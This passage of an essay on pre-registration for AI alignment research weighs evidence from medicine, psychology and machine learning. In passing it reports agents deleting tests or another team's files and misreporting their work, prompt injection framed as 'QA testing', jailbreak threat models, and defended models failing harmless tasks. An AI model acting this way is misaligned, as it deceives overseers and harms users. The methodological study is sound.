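2. If the researchers could have altered the claim, the measure or the analysis to suit whatever result came up, a false claim would probably have passed as well.
3. Readers usually can't see what the researchers altered, or what they would have altered had the results been different.
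4. A detailed plan with a trustworthy date before the results shows that the researchers made these choices without knowing which of them would succeed.

The date is therefore evidence of how hard the test was, but doesn't make the test any harder. Philosophers call this position weak predictivism, and one of them, Roger White, has described it as "not controversial". A strict follower of the likelihood principle would reject the opening premise, but could substitute Howson's calculation and would still want to know how adjustable the claim had been. The premise about the plan is the most likely to fail in practice, since a plan can be vague or its date misleading.

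If the argument is right, the order should not matter when readers can see that the prediction could not have been adjusted to fit the result. The standard example is Mercury's orbit, which shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Astronomers had known this for decades before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, yet physicists still counted the explanation as strong confirmation of the theory. Nothing in the theory could have been tuned to fit Mercury's orbit. The size of the shift follows from the equations and the Sun's mass, which is known from other evidence, so a sealed forecast made before the shift was discovered would have added almost nothing.

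Mayo goes further and defends some claims that people construct directly from the data. If a teacher computes a class's average test score, the claim "the average is *x*" comes from the scores, but it would be very unlikely to fit them if it were false. Mayo also gives the example of police who have no suspect and search an entire DNA database for a match with a sample from a crime. A match is still strong evidence if false matches are extremely rare. A false-match rate of one in a million is too high for a database of a million innocent people, because the chance of at least one false match would be about 63%.

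For some claims about AI models, the order of prediction and result doesn't matter. Anyone with the log can establish that a coding agent deleted a test and then reported converting it, whether or not they suspected this beforehand. The order does matter for the claim that the agent did so because its training rewarded the appearance of success. That explanation has no equations, and a researcher can adjust it in many ways to fit the results.

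### Twenty chances to succeed

Suppose a developer tests a useless method on 20 failure types and counts an improvement as real if it passes at the 5% level. This means that, on each test, a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work and a 95% chance of not doing so. If the tests are independent, the chance that the method appears to work on none of them is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance of at least one apparent success is therefore

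1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If the developer had named a single failure type beforehand, the chance of an apparent success on it would have been 5%. In practice, failure types are often related, which lowers the 64%, though never below 5%.

The developer can correct for this without registration by dividing the 5% by the number of tests and requiring each result to pass at the 0.25% level. This reduces the chance of any false success to just under 5%. But the correction works only if readers know that there were 20 tests, because if the paper mentions only three, they will correct for three.

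Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) argue in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology* that people worry too much about this calculation. When a researcher tests 20 hypotheses once each, the risk of a false alarm on any particular one is still 5%. Only the claim that at least one of the 20 is true carries the larger risk, and they say that scientists rarely care about that claim. They may be right about psychology, but a developer who finds one improvement among 20 failure types and concludes that the method works is making that claim, so the larger risk applies.

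They also describe how researchers can avoid correcting for multiple tests even when every hypothesis is registered. A researcher who registers ten hypotheses for a single study of brain recordings has to correct for ten tests, but one who runs the same study ten times, registering one hypothesis each time, makes no correction.

### The choices open to experimenters

Researchers can vary more than the failure types. Vaccaro lists 31 choices that researchers make when experimenting with AI agents, under seven headings from selecting the agent to writing up the results. Social scientists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. Many have equivalents in studies of people, such as which outliers to drop and which statistical test to use. Others are new, such as which version of a model to test, how random its answers should be, what tools and memory it has, and how much text it may produce.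 If the model refuses to answer, the researcher can ask again, leave the refusal out, or count it as a result. Each option may be defensible, and a researcher can drift towards the ones that give the hoped-for answer without intending to deceive anyone.

To show how much these choices can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The simulation combined nine models from three families, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 versions of the experiment. Vaccaro scored each version on an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The scores ranged from strongly negative, where the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.0.

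A researcher could therefore have truthfully reported that language models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. The researcher could even have picked three models from different companies that all showed the effect and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and takes no position on whether language models really anchor. Some of the variation may well be real, since nine models answering five questions need not all behave alike. But a reader who sees only one of the 2,430 versions can't tell that others gave different results.

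This kind of search is harder in studies of people because researchers have to recruit and pay participants and obtain ethical approval, so few can run an experiment 50 times. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed questions and scoring rules leave researchers less to vary. Experiments with AI agents are also cheap to rerun, and researchers can change more of the setup.

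Horton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it is hard to see what pre-registration would add when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. But such an inexpensive, quick experiment is also easy to repeat until it succeeds by chance. A researcher who tests a useless method at the 5% significance level will need 20 independent tries, on average, to get a false success, which would cost $20 and take ten minutes.

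Vaccaro points out that published code reproduces the version of an experiment that the researcher settled on, while the abandoned versions stay hidden. Others argue that publishing the code is enough, because an experiment that is easy to run is also easy to check. A sceptic could try alternative versions, but reviewers with deadlines seldom will.

Registration is also easier to abuse when experiments are inexpensive. A researcher can run an experiment, see what works, register it and run it again on the same day. Vaccaro's proposed template asks for a history of trial runs, but this relies on researchers being honest. Registering an analysis for models that do not exist yet, as one team did in March 2026, is much harder to abuse.

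### The objection from weak theory

Some critics think the focus on flexible analysis misses the main problem. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue against two defences of pre-registration: that it solves statistical problems such as multiple testing, and that it nudges researchers into thinking harder. They think how much a statistical test can reveal about a theory depends entirely on how well the statistical model represents that theory. If the two are only loosely connected, better statistics won't help much. They also see little reason to expect that filling in a registration will lead researchers to better theories.

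Oberauer and Lewandowsky illustrate the objection with two imaginary researchers. One starts from the theory that bodily actions activate related ideas. She predicts that leaping over a gap in the floor will bring to mind a "leap of faith" and make people score higher on a religiosity questionnaire. She registers the prediction, has some participants leap, and finds the effect. The other researcher is exploring data from a memory experiment and notices that people tend to confuse words that appeared close together in a list. He later learns that an established family of memory theories implies this pattern. By the usual standards, only the religiosity study counts as confirmation. Oberauer and Lewandowsky argue that the memory result is better evidence, because the memory theories would have to be wrong if the pattern were absent. If leaping had made no difference to religiosity, the first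 researcher could have blamed the gap, the questionnaire or the metaphor rather than her theory.

We can quantify how much the order of prediction and result matters by assuming that each theory starts with a 50% chance of being true, and that each experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| | Theory only suggests the effect | Theory strictly implies the effect |
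|---|---|---|
| Chance that the effect is real if the theory is true | 10% | 100% |
| Chance that the effect is real if the theory is false | 2% | 20% |
| Chance that the effect is real after a positive result | 51% | 96% |
| Chance that the theory is true after a positive result | 66% | 80% |
| Chance that the theory is true after a negative result | 48% | 20% |

When a theory only suggests an effect, a positive result is about as likely to be a false positive as a true one, and a negative result barely counts against the theory. Registering the prediction doesn't change this if the researcher runs a single honest test either way.

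A registered prediction can succeed and still count against the theory. In another of their scenarios, a researcher argues that a theory implies a certain result, registers it, and finds it. A colleague then writes the theory out as a computer model and discovers that it cannot produce that result. The researcher had reasoned wrongly from the theory, so the result is evidence against it. This could easily happen with an alignment method, since developers usually describe their mechanisms in ordinary language, where such mistakes are hard to spot.

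Oberauer and Lewandowsky also object to registered analysis plans. If there are 50 equally good ways to analyse an experiment and the researcher registers one at random, they think it would be odd to believe that one over the other 49. They would rather researchers run all the reasonable analyses, or a broad sample of them, and report how far they agree. They say registering the whole set would add nothing. That seems wrong, because somebody has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and Oberauer and Lewandowsky themselves observe that this judgement tends to shift once people have seen the results. Vaccaro suggests registering the full set along with a rule for combining the results, which keeps the advantage of running many analyses and stops the results from influencing which ones are included.

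The best reply to the wider objection is to claim less for pre-registration. According to Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, its purpose is to let other people judge how severe a test was, and it does not by itself make a study better or worse. If a registered study turns out to be a weak test, the registration helps readers see that. On this account, the critics are right that registering a prediction in advance cannot fix a flawed theory, but pre-registration is not meant to do so. The two sides may disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Donkin and Szollosi explain in *Unpacking the Disagreement* that when their group first called pre-registration "redundant", they meant that it is not diagnostic of good science, which Lakens could accept.

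Researchers still disagree over whether good theory makes the statistical precautions unnecessary. Lakens (2025) quotes Szollosi and colleagues as saying that statistical problems become irrelevant because "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary". This is true of general relativity and Mercury's orbit, but not of fields whose theories leave most comparisons open. By the critics' own account, psychology is largely such a field. Alignment research probably is too. A record of what researchers could adjust is most useful where theories are weak, because weak theories leave them the most freedom to adjust their claims.

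Lakens's reply does not address the problem of weak theory. In the error-reporting example, the developers forecast that agreement with false statements would not change. This forecast depends on their unstated assumption that learning to report one's own mistakes has no effect on willingness to contradict a user. When agreement falls, they can give up that assumption and keep the mechanism, because the date on the forecast proves only that they made it, not that the mechanism required it.

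How much the order of prediction and result matters depends on what developers want to establish. BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team, suggested in its response to Szollosi and colleagues that the case for pre-registration may be stronger for evaluating a policy than for testing a theory. Officials can learn whether a programme met its aims without knowing why. Likewise, a developer could register a forecast that a method will halve a model's false claims to have finished its work, and this would give outsiders a fair test of the method even if the developer offered no theory. Registering a mechanism as well is worthwhile only if the developer writes out each step from the mechanism to the forecast, including the assumptions, so that others can check whether the forecast follows.

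## What pre-registration has achieved in medicine, psychology and machine learning

Several fields have used pre-registration long enough to show whether it restrains researchers. Most studies of its effects count positive results, which are those that support the hypothesis being tested. If researchers without a registered plan sometimes pick the analysis that happens to succeed, positive results should be rarer among registered studies. They could also be rarer because researchers who register are more careful or test ideas they have more doubts about. The main studies compare researchers who registered with those who did not, and none assigned them at random.

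### From a registry entry to a registered report

People use the word "pre-registration" for commitments of very different strength. The weakest is a registry entry, a dated public record of a study's existence and broad topic. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) reports that the American Economic Association's registry for randomised trials requires only "skeletal" information. About half of the researchers who use it also attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses, outcome variables, statistical models and rules for cleaning the data. The association doesn't check these plans. Psychologists normally take "pre-registration" to include such a plan, so the word implies a stronger commitment in psychology than in economics.

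*Practical routes to preregistration* (2025) describes registered reports, which add outside review. Authors send a journal their introduction and methods before collecting data. If the reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish it whatever the results, provided the authors follow the agreed methods. After that, the authors can make only minor changes, with the editor's approval, though they may add exploratory analyses at the end. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it.

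A registered report therefore restricts the journal as well as the researchers, because the editor can't reject a paper because its result is dull. A bare registry entry does little to restrict either. The proposal for alignment methods requires something close to a full plan, plus a mechanism.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence from medicine comes from large trials of heart treatments. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Each trial had a primary outcome, the main thing the treatment was meant to change, such as deaths or heart attacks. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000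 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing them.

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin point out that if investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials could have reported a success, and the difference between the two periods might have largely disappeared. This adds to the case for registration made by the before-and-after comparison, because it shows how often investigators could have reported a success by switching outcomes. It doesn't show that earlier investigators did this, although 7 of the 30 earlier papers never specified a primary outcome.

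Kaplan and Irvin also looked for other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common in the later trials (64%) as in the earlier ones (60%), so the later treatments were not tested against tougher alternatives. But ordinary heart care had improved, which left new treatments less to add. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Reporting standards also tightened around the same time. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow a causal conclusion.

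Funding for 18 of the 25 registered trials began before the registry opened, so investigators probably registered many of them partway through. A late registration can still commit investigators to a primary outcome before the results are in, but some of the effect attributed to registration may come from protocols they had written years earlier.

Other medical evidence is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study in which Fang and Humphreys found no change in results near the significance cut-off after medical journals began to require registration. They also cite Oostrom, who found that registration requirements reduced drug trials' tendency to favour the sponsor. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, mention one comparison in which registered and unregistered trials had similar outcomes, and two in which unregistered trials showed larger effects.

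### Who checks the plan

Registration can restrain researchers only if somebody compares the finished paper with the plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Each trial took between one and seven hours to check. The team accepted any change of outcome that the paper declared, since there are often good reasons for one.

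Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new. The 87% sounds worse than it is, because a single secondary outcome could be enough for a trial to be counted. A much more serious problem is that 13 trials left out a planned primary outcome altogether.

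The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. All five journals had publicly endorsed guidelines that require authors to declare changes to outcomes, yet the *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it didn't affect the main results.

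COMPare had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it can't show whether registration improved reporting. Without registration, the discrepancies might have been worse, and nobody outside the trials could have found them. The project does show that a compulsory registry did not by itself make authors report what they had planned, or make editors insist that they do so.

Psychologists have had similar trouble. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a badge for pre-registration from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its deviations, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. A reader who took the badge to mean that a study had followed its plan would usually have been wrong. These were among the first psychologists to use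 the badge, though, and later ones may have done better.

### Positive results in psychology

Five comparisons of registered and unregistered work give very different answers, and they looked at different kinds of registration. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (Schäfer and Schwarz, 2019) combined registered reports with studies that had only a posted plan, as did the comparison by Toth and colleagues. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports and matched 193 studies with posted plans to 193 unregistered ones on related topics.

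Wiseman and Watt studied parapsychology, the search for psychic powers. Edinburgh University's Koestler Parapsychology Unit has run a registry for such experiments since 2012. Its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study and have asked for revisions to almost all of them. Researchers can't withdraw or hide a plan once testing has begun.

| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
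|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Registered reports and posted plans | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Registered reports and posted plans | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Posted plans | 69% | 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Plans reviewed by a registry | 16% | 47% |

The gap is widest where somebody reviewed the plan beforehand and disappears where researchers only posted one. Wiseman and Watt suggest that registries reduce questionable practices only when they involve real scrutiny and transparency. The table is consistent with this but can't establish it, because registered reports also come with a promise of publication, which would raise the share of negative results in print even if no researcher changed an analysis. Scheel and colleagues consider both causes plausible. Researchers may also choose the format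 for hypotheses they expect to fail.

Van den Akker and colleagues predicted that pre-registered studies would report fewer positive results and smaller effects than unregistered ones, but found no significant difference in either. They conclude that their data give no convincing evidence that pre-registration prevents p-hacking. The registered studies were larger (a median of 216 participants against 116) and more often justified their sample size with a power calculation (55% against 23%). However, the team acknowledges that the larger samples may be due to the kind of researcher who registers.

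The lack of a difference is not strong evidence that posted plans are useless. The team counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis in the registered studies, but nearly every statistical result in the results section, including minor ones, in the unregistered studies. They think this lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered group. The comparison is also imprecise, since its 99% confidence interval is compatible with a share of positive results among registered studies anywhere from about 55% to 79%. Schäfer and Schwarz also found small effects in both kinds of registered work, with an average correlation of 0.18 in registered reports and 0.22 in studies with only a posted plan. Those two figures should have been further apart if outside review made all the difference.

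Parapsychology is a useful test case because it offers a baseline that most of psychology lacks, where nobody knows how many hypotheses are true or how many positive results to expect. If psychic powers don't exist, every positive result is a mistake of some kind, and only about 5% of tests should succeed by chance. The unregistered studies succeeded at more than nine times that rate, and the registered ones still succeeded at about three times that rate. Wiseman and Watt mention possible faults that pre-registration would not fix, such as poor randomisation or clues that reach participants through the ordinary senses.

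Wiseman and Watt call their findings "indicative rather than definitive". Sceptics may be more willing than believers to register an experiment, which would produce a similar gap. Watt also helped to found the registry, and the analysis was exploratory. But an older scheme shows the same pattern. Between 1976 and 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early version of registered reports. In those reports, 8.4% of the results were significant, compared with 28.4% in the journal's other papers.

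Some psychologists have worried that registration would make research duller. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar subjects. They rated the registered reports higher for rigour and overall quality, and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. The study compared only published papers, so it leaves out ideas that researchers never pursued because they were hard to plan.

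### A plan or only an entry

Economics offers the most direct evidence on how much the detail in a pre-registration matters. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021, and examined those close to the 5% significance threshold. If researchers adjust their analyses until a result just passes, or journals prefer results that pass, too many results will just pass the threshold and too few will just miss it.

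The researchers had registered 83 of these trials before they ended, 44 with a pre-analysis plan and 39 without. Registration with a plan was associated with a smaller surplus, at least around the 5% threshold, but registration alone had no detectable association.

This is still a correlation. Researchers who write full plans may differ from those who don't, and the method can't distinguish p-hacking from the preferences of journals. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not last if journals made plans compulsory. They call their own study exploratory because they posted its plan after collecting the test results, though before recording which trials had plans, and they can't prove that they hadn't analysed anything by then.

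Compulsory registration has had limited success in economics so far. Since January 2018, the American Economic Association's journals have required researchers to register field experiments, but they can do so after the trial ends. Only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. Across all 15 journals, the share of trials registered in time rose from under 15% in 2018 to 40% in 2021. Only 29 of the 314 articles meet a stricter definition that requires registration before the trial starts.

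### A retracted success story

The news report *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor* describes a paper by Protzko and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in November 2023 and since retracted. The paper credited pre-registration, large samples and open methods with raising the replication rate of 16 new findings to 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses. One co-author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes pre-registration.

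The paper stated that its authors had pre-registered the analyses, but critics looked for the registration and couldn't find it. According to the blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a week after the critics wrote to them, the authors could not say whether one existed for those analyses. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer argued that the project had originally set out to study whether investigating a phenomenon scientifically makes it weaker, and not to study replicability.

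The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing the missing registration, measures and analyses chosen by people who already knew the data, and incomplete reporting. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman reviewed the paper for the journal's investigation. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), she also reported finding only a handful of the registrations claimed for the pilot studies. One commenter on her post said that if such faults were enough, journals would have to retract a huge number of papers. Another pointed out that reviewers had raised several of the problems before publication and the journal had published the paper anyway.

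The retraction removes the 86% figure from the evidence that pre-registration works, but it doesn't show that pre-registration fails. The study's design could not have supported a causal claim in any case. The retraction also shows that a study described as "preregistered" can be cited before anyone checks its registration. Before the retraction, *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, itself a registered report, had cited the result as evidence that pre-registration and similar practices can "drastically increase the replication rate".

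### Trials in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried the strongest form of pre-registration, but only on a small scale. Henriques and colleagues ran a trial in computer vision in 2019, and the AI conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021. *The pre-registration experiment*, written by the organisers of the first workshop, criticises the field for rewarding researchers who beat the best previous score on a benchmark. Researchers therefore don't report their failures, and other groups waste time repeating them.

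The workshops reviewed papers in two stages. Authors first submitted a paper that argued for an idea and described how they would test it, but included no experimental results. Reviewers had no scores to compare, so they had to judge the argument and the design. If a paper was accepted, its authors then ran the experiments. The organisers called this pre-registration, but it was much closer to a registered report.

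The proceedings of the 2020 workshop contain 23 papers, on topics such as video generation, object detection and hybrid quantum learning. None of their titles mentions an alignment method. *The pre-registration workshop*, by the organisers of the 2021 event, calls the first one a success and says that several people asked for it to be repeated. The workshops showed that machine-learning researchers will submit papers without results and that reviewers can assess them. They couldn't show whether the format changed what researchers found or reported, because there was no matched group of ordinary papers for comparison.

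*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter method that needs no reviewers. It was meant to prevent researchers from framing a prediction task in several ways and publishing only the best result. In an earlier study of social media, a model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was right almost 100% of the time, while one that predicted the number of shares explained only about 35% of the variation. The first task is easier because few posts reach ten shares, so a model can score well by nearly always answering no.

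Their template has two forms. Researchers complete the first before training a model, recording the question, the outcome, the data, the measure of success and the rival methods. They complete the second after training but before opening the test data, recording the final model and its settings, any changes from the first form, and whether anyone has already looked at the test data.

Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the template in 90-minute sessions while trying to predict depression among teenagers from survey answers. Several needed reminders to commit to a definite choice. One student registered a way of filling in missing answers and came to prefer another during training, but kept to the first because of the template. Hofman and colleagues don't report whether this made the model's score more accurate.

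Afterwards, the researchers asked the students what they would do if the model performed worse than expected on the test data. Three of the six described steps such as adjusting the model and testing it again, even though they had just used a procedure designed to prevent this. Such steps would make the final score too optimistic unless the students reported them. Five of the six still saw benefits in the template.

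The study had only six students, all from one department, and no comparison group, so it can't measure the effect of registration. It does suggest that a form won't do much for people who don't understand its purpose. One student noted that a researcher could depart from a registered plan without others noticing, and another wanted software to log and date each step. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, Hullman, one of the researchers, conceded that "it's still an honor system".

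Neither approach has become normal practice in AI. *Reproducibility* reviewed these efforts in 2025, described the workshops as small with few submissions, and listed no workshops after 2021. It called for a mandate, but the most visible activity in 2026 has come from individual researchers, such as Vaccaro and the team that registered an analysis for future models.

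## Naming the failures a method should and should not reduce

In economics, registering a trial without a detailed plan had no detectable link to fewer borderline results. A detailed plan for evaluating an alignment method has to start by defining the failures. For example, a forecast that a method will reduce sycophancy but not deception means little until the researchers have defined both.

### What makes a failure type usable

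To forecast a type of failure, researchers need a definition of it, a test that applies the definition to a model's behavior, and a way to distinguish it from similar failures. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) provides most of this for two kinds of sycophancy. It defines sycophantic agreement as a model repeating a user's false claim. The researchers first asked each question neutrally and kept only the cases in which the model knew the right answer. This separates sycophancy from ignorance, since a model that has the fact wrong can agree with a false claim without being sycophantic.

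The same study defines sycophantic praise as exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic", whether or not the user is right. The researchers acknowledge that they don't distinguish this from deserved praise. A method that just made a model colder towards everyone would therefore count as an improvement.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) lists eleven failure types with a one-line definition of each. It defines deception as misrepresenting one's own actions, knowledge or intent, and reward hacking as exploiting the literal criteria of an evaluation while violating the spirit of the task. These definitions overlap. An agent that skips half the files it was asked to review but reports a full review has misrepresented its actions. If it did so because graders reward reports that look complete, it has also hacked its reward. A team that predicts its method will reduce deception but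 not change reward hacking has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases. Otherwise, it can classify them in whichever way favors its prediction.

Commercial tests raise the same difficulty. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a reward-hacking test in December 2026 with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. As Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the firm counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary as reward hacking. In one example, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it. Another tester could reasonably have classed this as exceeding authority or as failing to disclose a mistake. The choice hardly matters for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 0.8%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%,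 but it could easily matter when evaluating a training method that is supposed to reduce one of these failures by a few percentage points.

### Behaviour, cause and circumstance

Researchers can classify failures by what the model does, why it does it, or when it does it. Behaviour is the easiest to test, because a log or transcript is often enough. But one behaviour can have several causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) points out that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, one because it seeks approval and the other because it avoids conflict. A remedy that works on one may therefore have no effect on the other.

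Classifying failures by cause makes it easier to say what a method should fix. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) divides sycophancy into combinations of traits from personality psychology and makes a prediction about each. One combines emotional resonance with the user and a readiness to give way. The researchers predict that strengthening this combination inside the model will increase agreement, particularly with emotionally charged statements, and that removing it will make replies more critical. For a more calculating combination, they predict agreement accompanied by praise.

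A cause can also be a stage of training. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning seemed to matter less, which the team had not expected. If that is right, a method that changes only the reinforcement learning should not be credited with those properties. The team warns that the finding may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini. Any classification of failures by cause carries this risk because it depends on a theory of the causes, which may be wrong.

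Classifying by circumstance means specifying the users, tasks and prompts for which a claim holds. This is necessary because models can behave well on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembles their harmful training data, as the experiments on conditional misalignment showed.

The developers of the invented error-reporting training could make a different claim under each scheme. If they name failures by behaviour, they could claim that the training reduces false reports of finished work. If they name them by cause, they could claim that it reduces every failure that comes from rewarding the appearance of completion, which is broader and harder to prove. If they name them by circumstance, they might claim only that the model reports honestly on coding tasks with a complete log. A good forecast would probably use all three, naming the behaviour to measure, the cause that explains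 the expected change, and the circumstances in which the claim applies.

A badly chosen category can make a harmful method look successful. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, separate harmful content from harmful actions. Instructions for a crime are harmful whoever asks for them, whereas deleting an account is harmful only if the user hasn't authorised it. They cite tests of models trained to reject prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. On a standard benchmark, a defended model could reject over 90% of attacks. But some attacks avoided the wording the model had learned to treat as dangerous. One example asked it to remove a user's account "as part of QA testing". The defended model carried out the deletion in 78% of such attacks, while the original model refused the example request.

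Li and Zhao propose counting an agent's action as aligned only if it meets three conditions:

aligned = accomplishes the user's task AND stays within the authority granted AND obeys no injected instruction

Most tests record only whether the model refused. Suppose two agents complete the same harmless task, one with a tool limited to a single folder and the other with a tool that can reach the whole account. Both get full marks, although the second exceeded its authority. Predicting how often a model will refuse therefore doesn't predict whether it will stay within its authority.

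They also argue that no training on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe, because the authority granted never appears in the text the model reads. This is too strong, since developers can write a user's permissions into the prompt and often do. The argument better supports testing authority separately.

### Stating the attacker

Researchers studying adversarial examples faced vague claims of safety long before alignment researchers did. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system err, such as a picture with slightly altered pixels that a classifier mislabels. By 2019, researchers had proposed many defences, most of which others had quickly broken. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that every defence needs a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without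 one, they wrote, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to falsify. For instance, almost any defence will fail against an attacker who can rewrite the network itself.

For images, a typical threat model lets the attacker replace a picture *x* with an altered picture *x′* as long as

D(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between the pictures and ε is the largest difference allowed. Researchers can measure the difference in several ways. The L₂ distance combines the changes to all the pixels, while the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one of them. Suppose a defence's designers claim that it withstands L₂ changes of up to 1.5. If someone defeats it with L∞ changes of less than 0.1, Carlini and colleagues would call this useful research but not a break of the defence, because the designers never claimed to withstand that kind of attack.

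This rule protects honest designers, but a designer could exploit it by choosing a weak attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore added that designers should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, apart from replaceable secrets such as keys. They called resisting an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists "an absolute bare-minimum" and saw no justification for studying such attackers.

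Current papers on jailbreaks show both the value of the practice and its limits. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes a defence that rewrites prompts before the model sees them, and distinguishes three attackers: one who doesn't know about the defence, one who knows that some defence exists, and one who knows the exact rule. The paper expressly claims no robustness against the attacker who knows the rule, and its experiments directly test only the one who doesn't know about the defence. This is a weak test by the 2019 standard, but readers can tell because the paper states its scope. The choice of attacker can even reverse a comparison. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that, on one model, one of two defences was stronger against fixed attacks and the other was stronger against an attacker who could adapt.

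A precisely defined scope can still cover the wrong failures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* argues that most defence papers had studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Carlini and colleagues conceded that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, but defended using them because a system that fails under such limits will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. The alignment equivalent would be a test of whether a model misreports its work on simple tasks with no pressure to succeed. Failure would be informative, but a pass would be little evidence that the model reports honestly on harder tasks.

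Reviewers can also discourage researchers from being honest about a method's scope. Carlini, in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, complained that reviewers seemed to want papers to claim success under every threat model, although nearly any paper that did so was wrong. If reviewers of alignment papers want the same, a team that lists the failures its method won't fix will be at a disadvantage to a team that leaves them out.

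### What a drug label leaves out

A drug label can identify both conditions the drug isn't expected to treat and patients for whom evidence is missing. On the US label for sitagliptin, a drug for type 2 diabetes, the manufacturer advises against using it for type 1 diabetes, where its mechanism gives a reason to expect no useful effect. The manufacturer also discloses that it hasn't studied the drug in patients with a history of pancreatitis, and lists side effects separately.

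Developers of alignment methods could make the same distinctions. "We predict that agreement with false statements won't change" is a forecast, and it helps to test a mechanism because results could prove it wrong. "We didn't test the model in languages other than English" doesn't help, since no result could contradict it. A long list of untested conditions is therefore no substitute for naming one failure that the method should not change.

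A pre-registration should list a method's possible harms separately. In the tests that Li and Zhao cite, models with defence training failed at the first step of 47–77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. A developer who predicted only the effect on attacks would have missed these failures.

The comparison with medicine is limited because a regulator reviews the wording of a drug label and can hold the manufacturer to it, but nobody does this for the stated scope of an alignment paper.

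### Comparing techniques against one list

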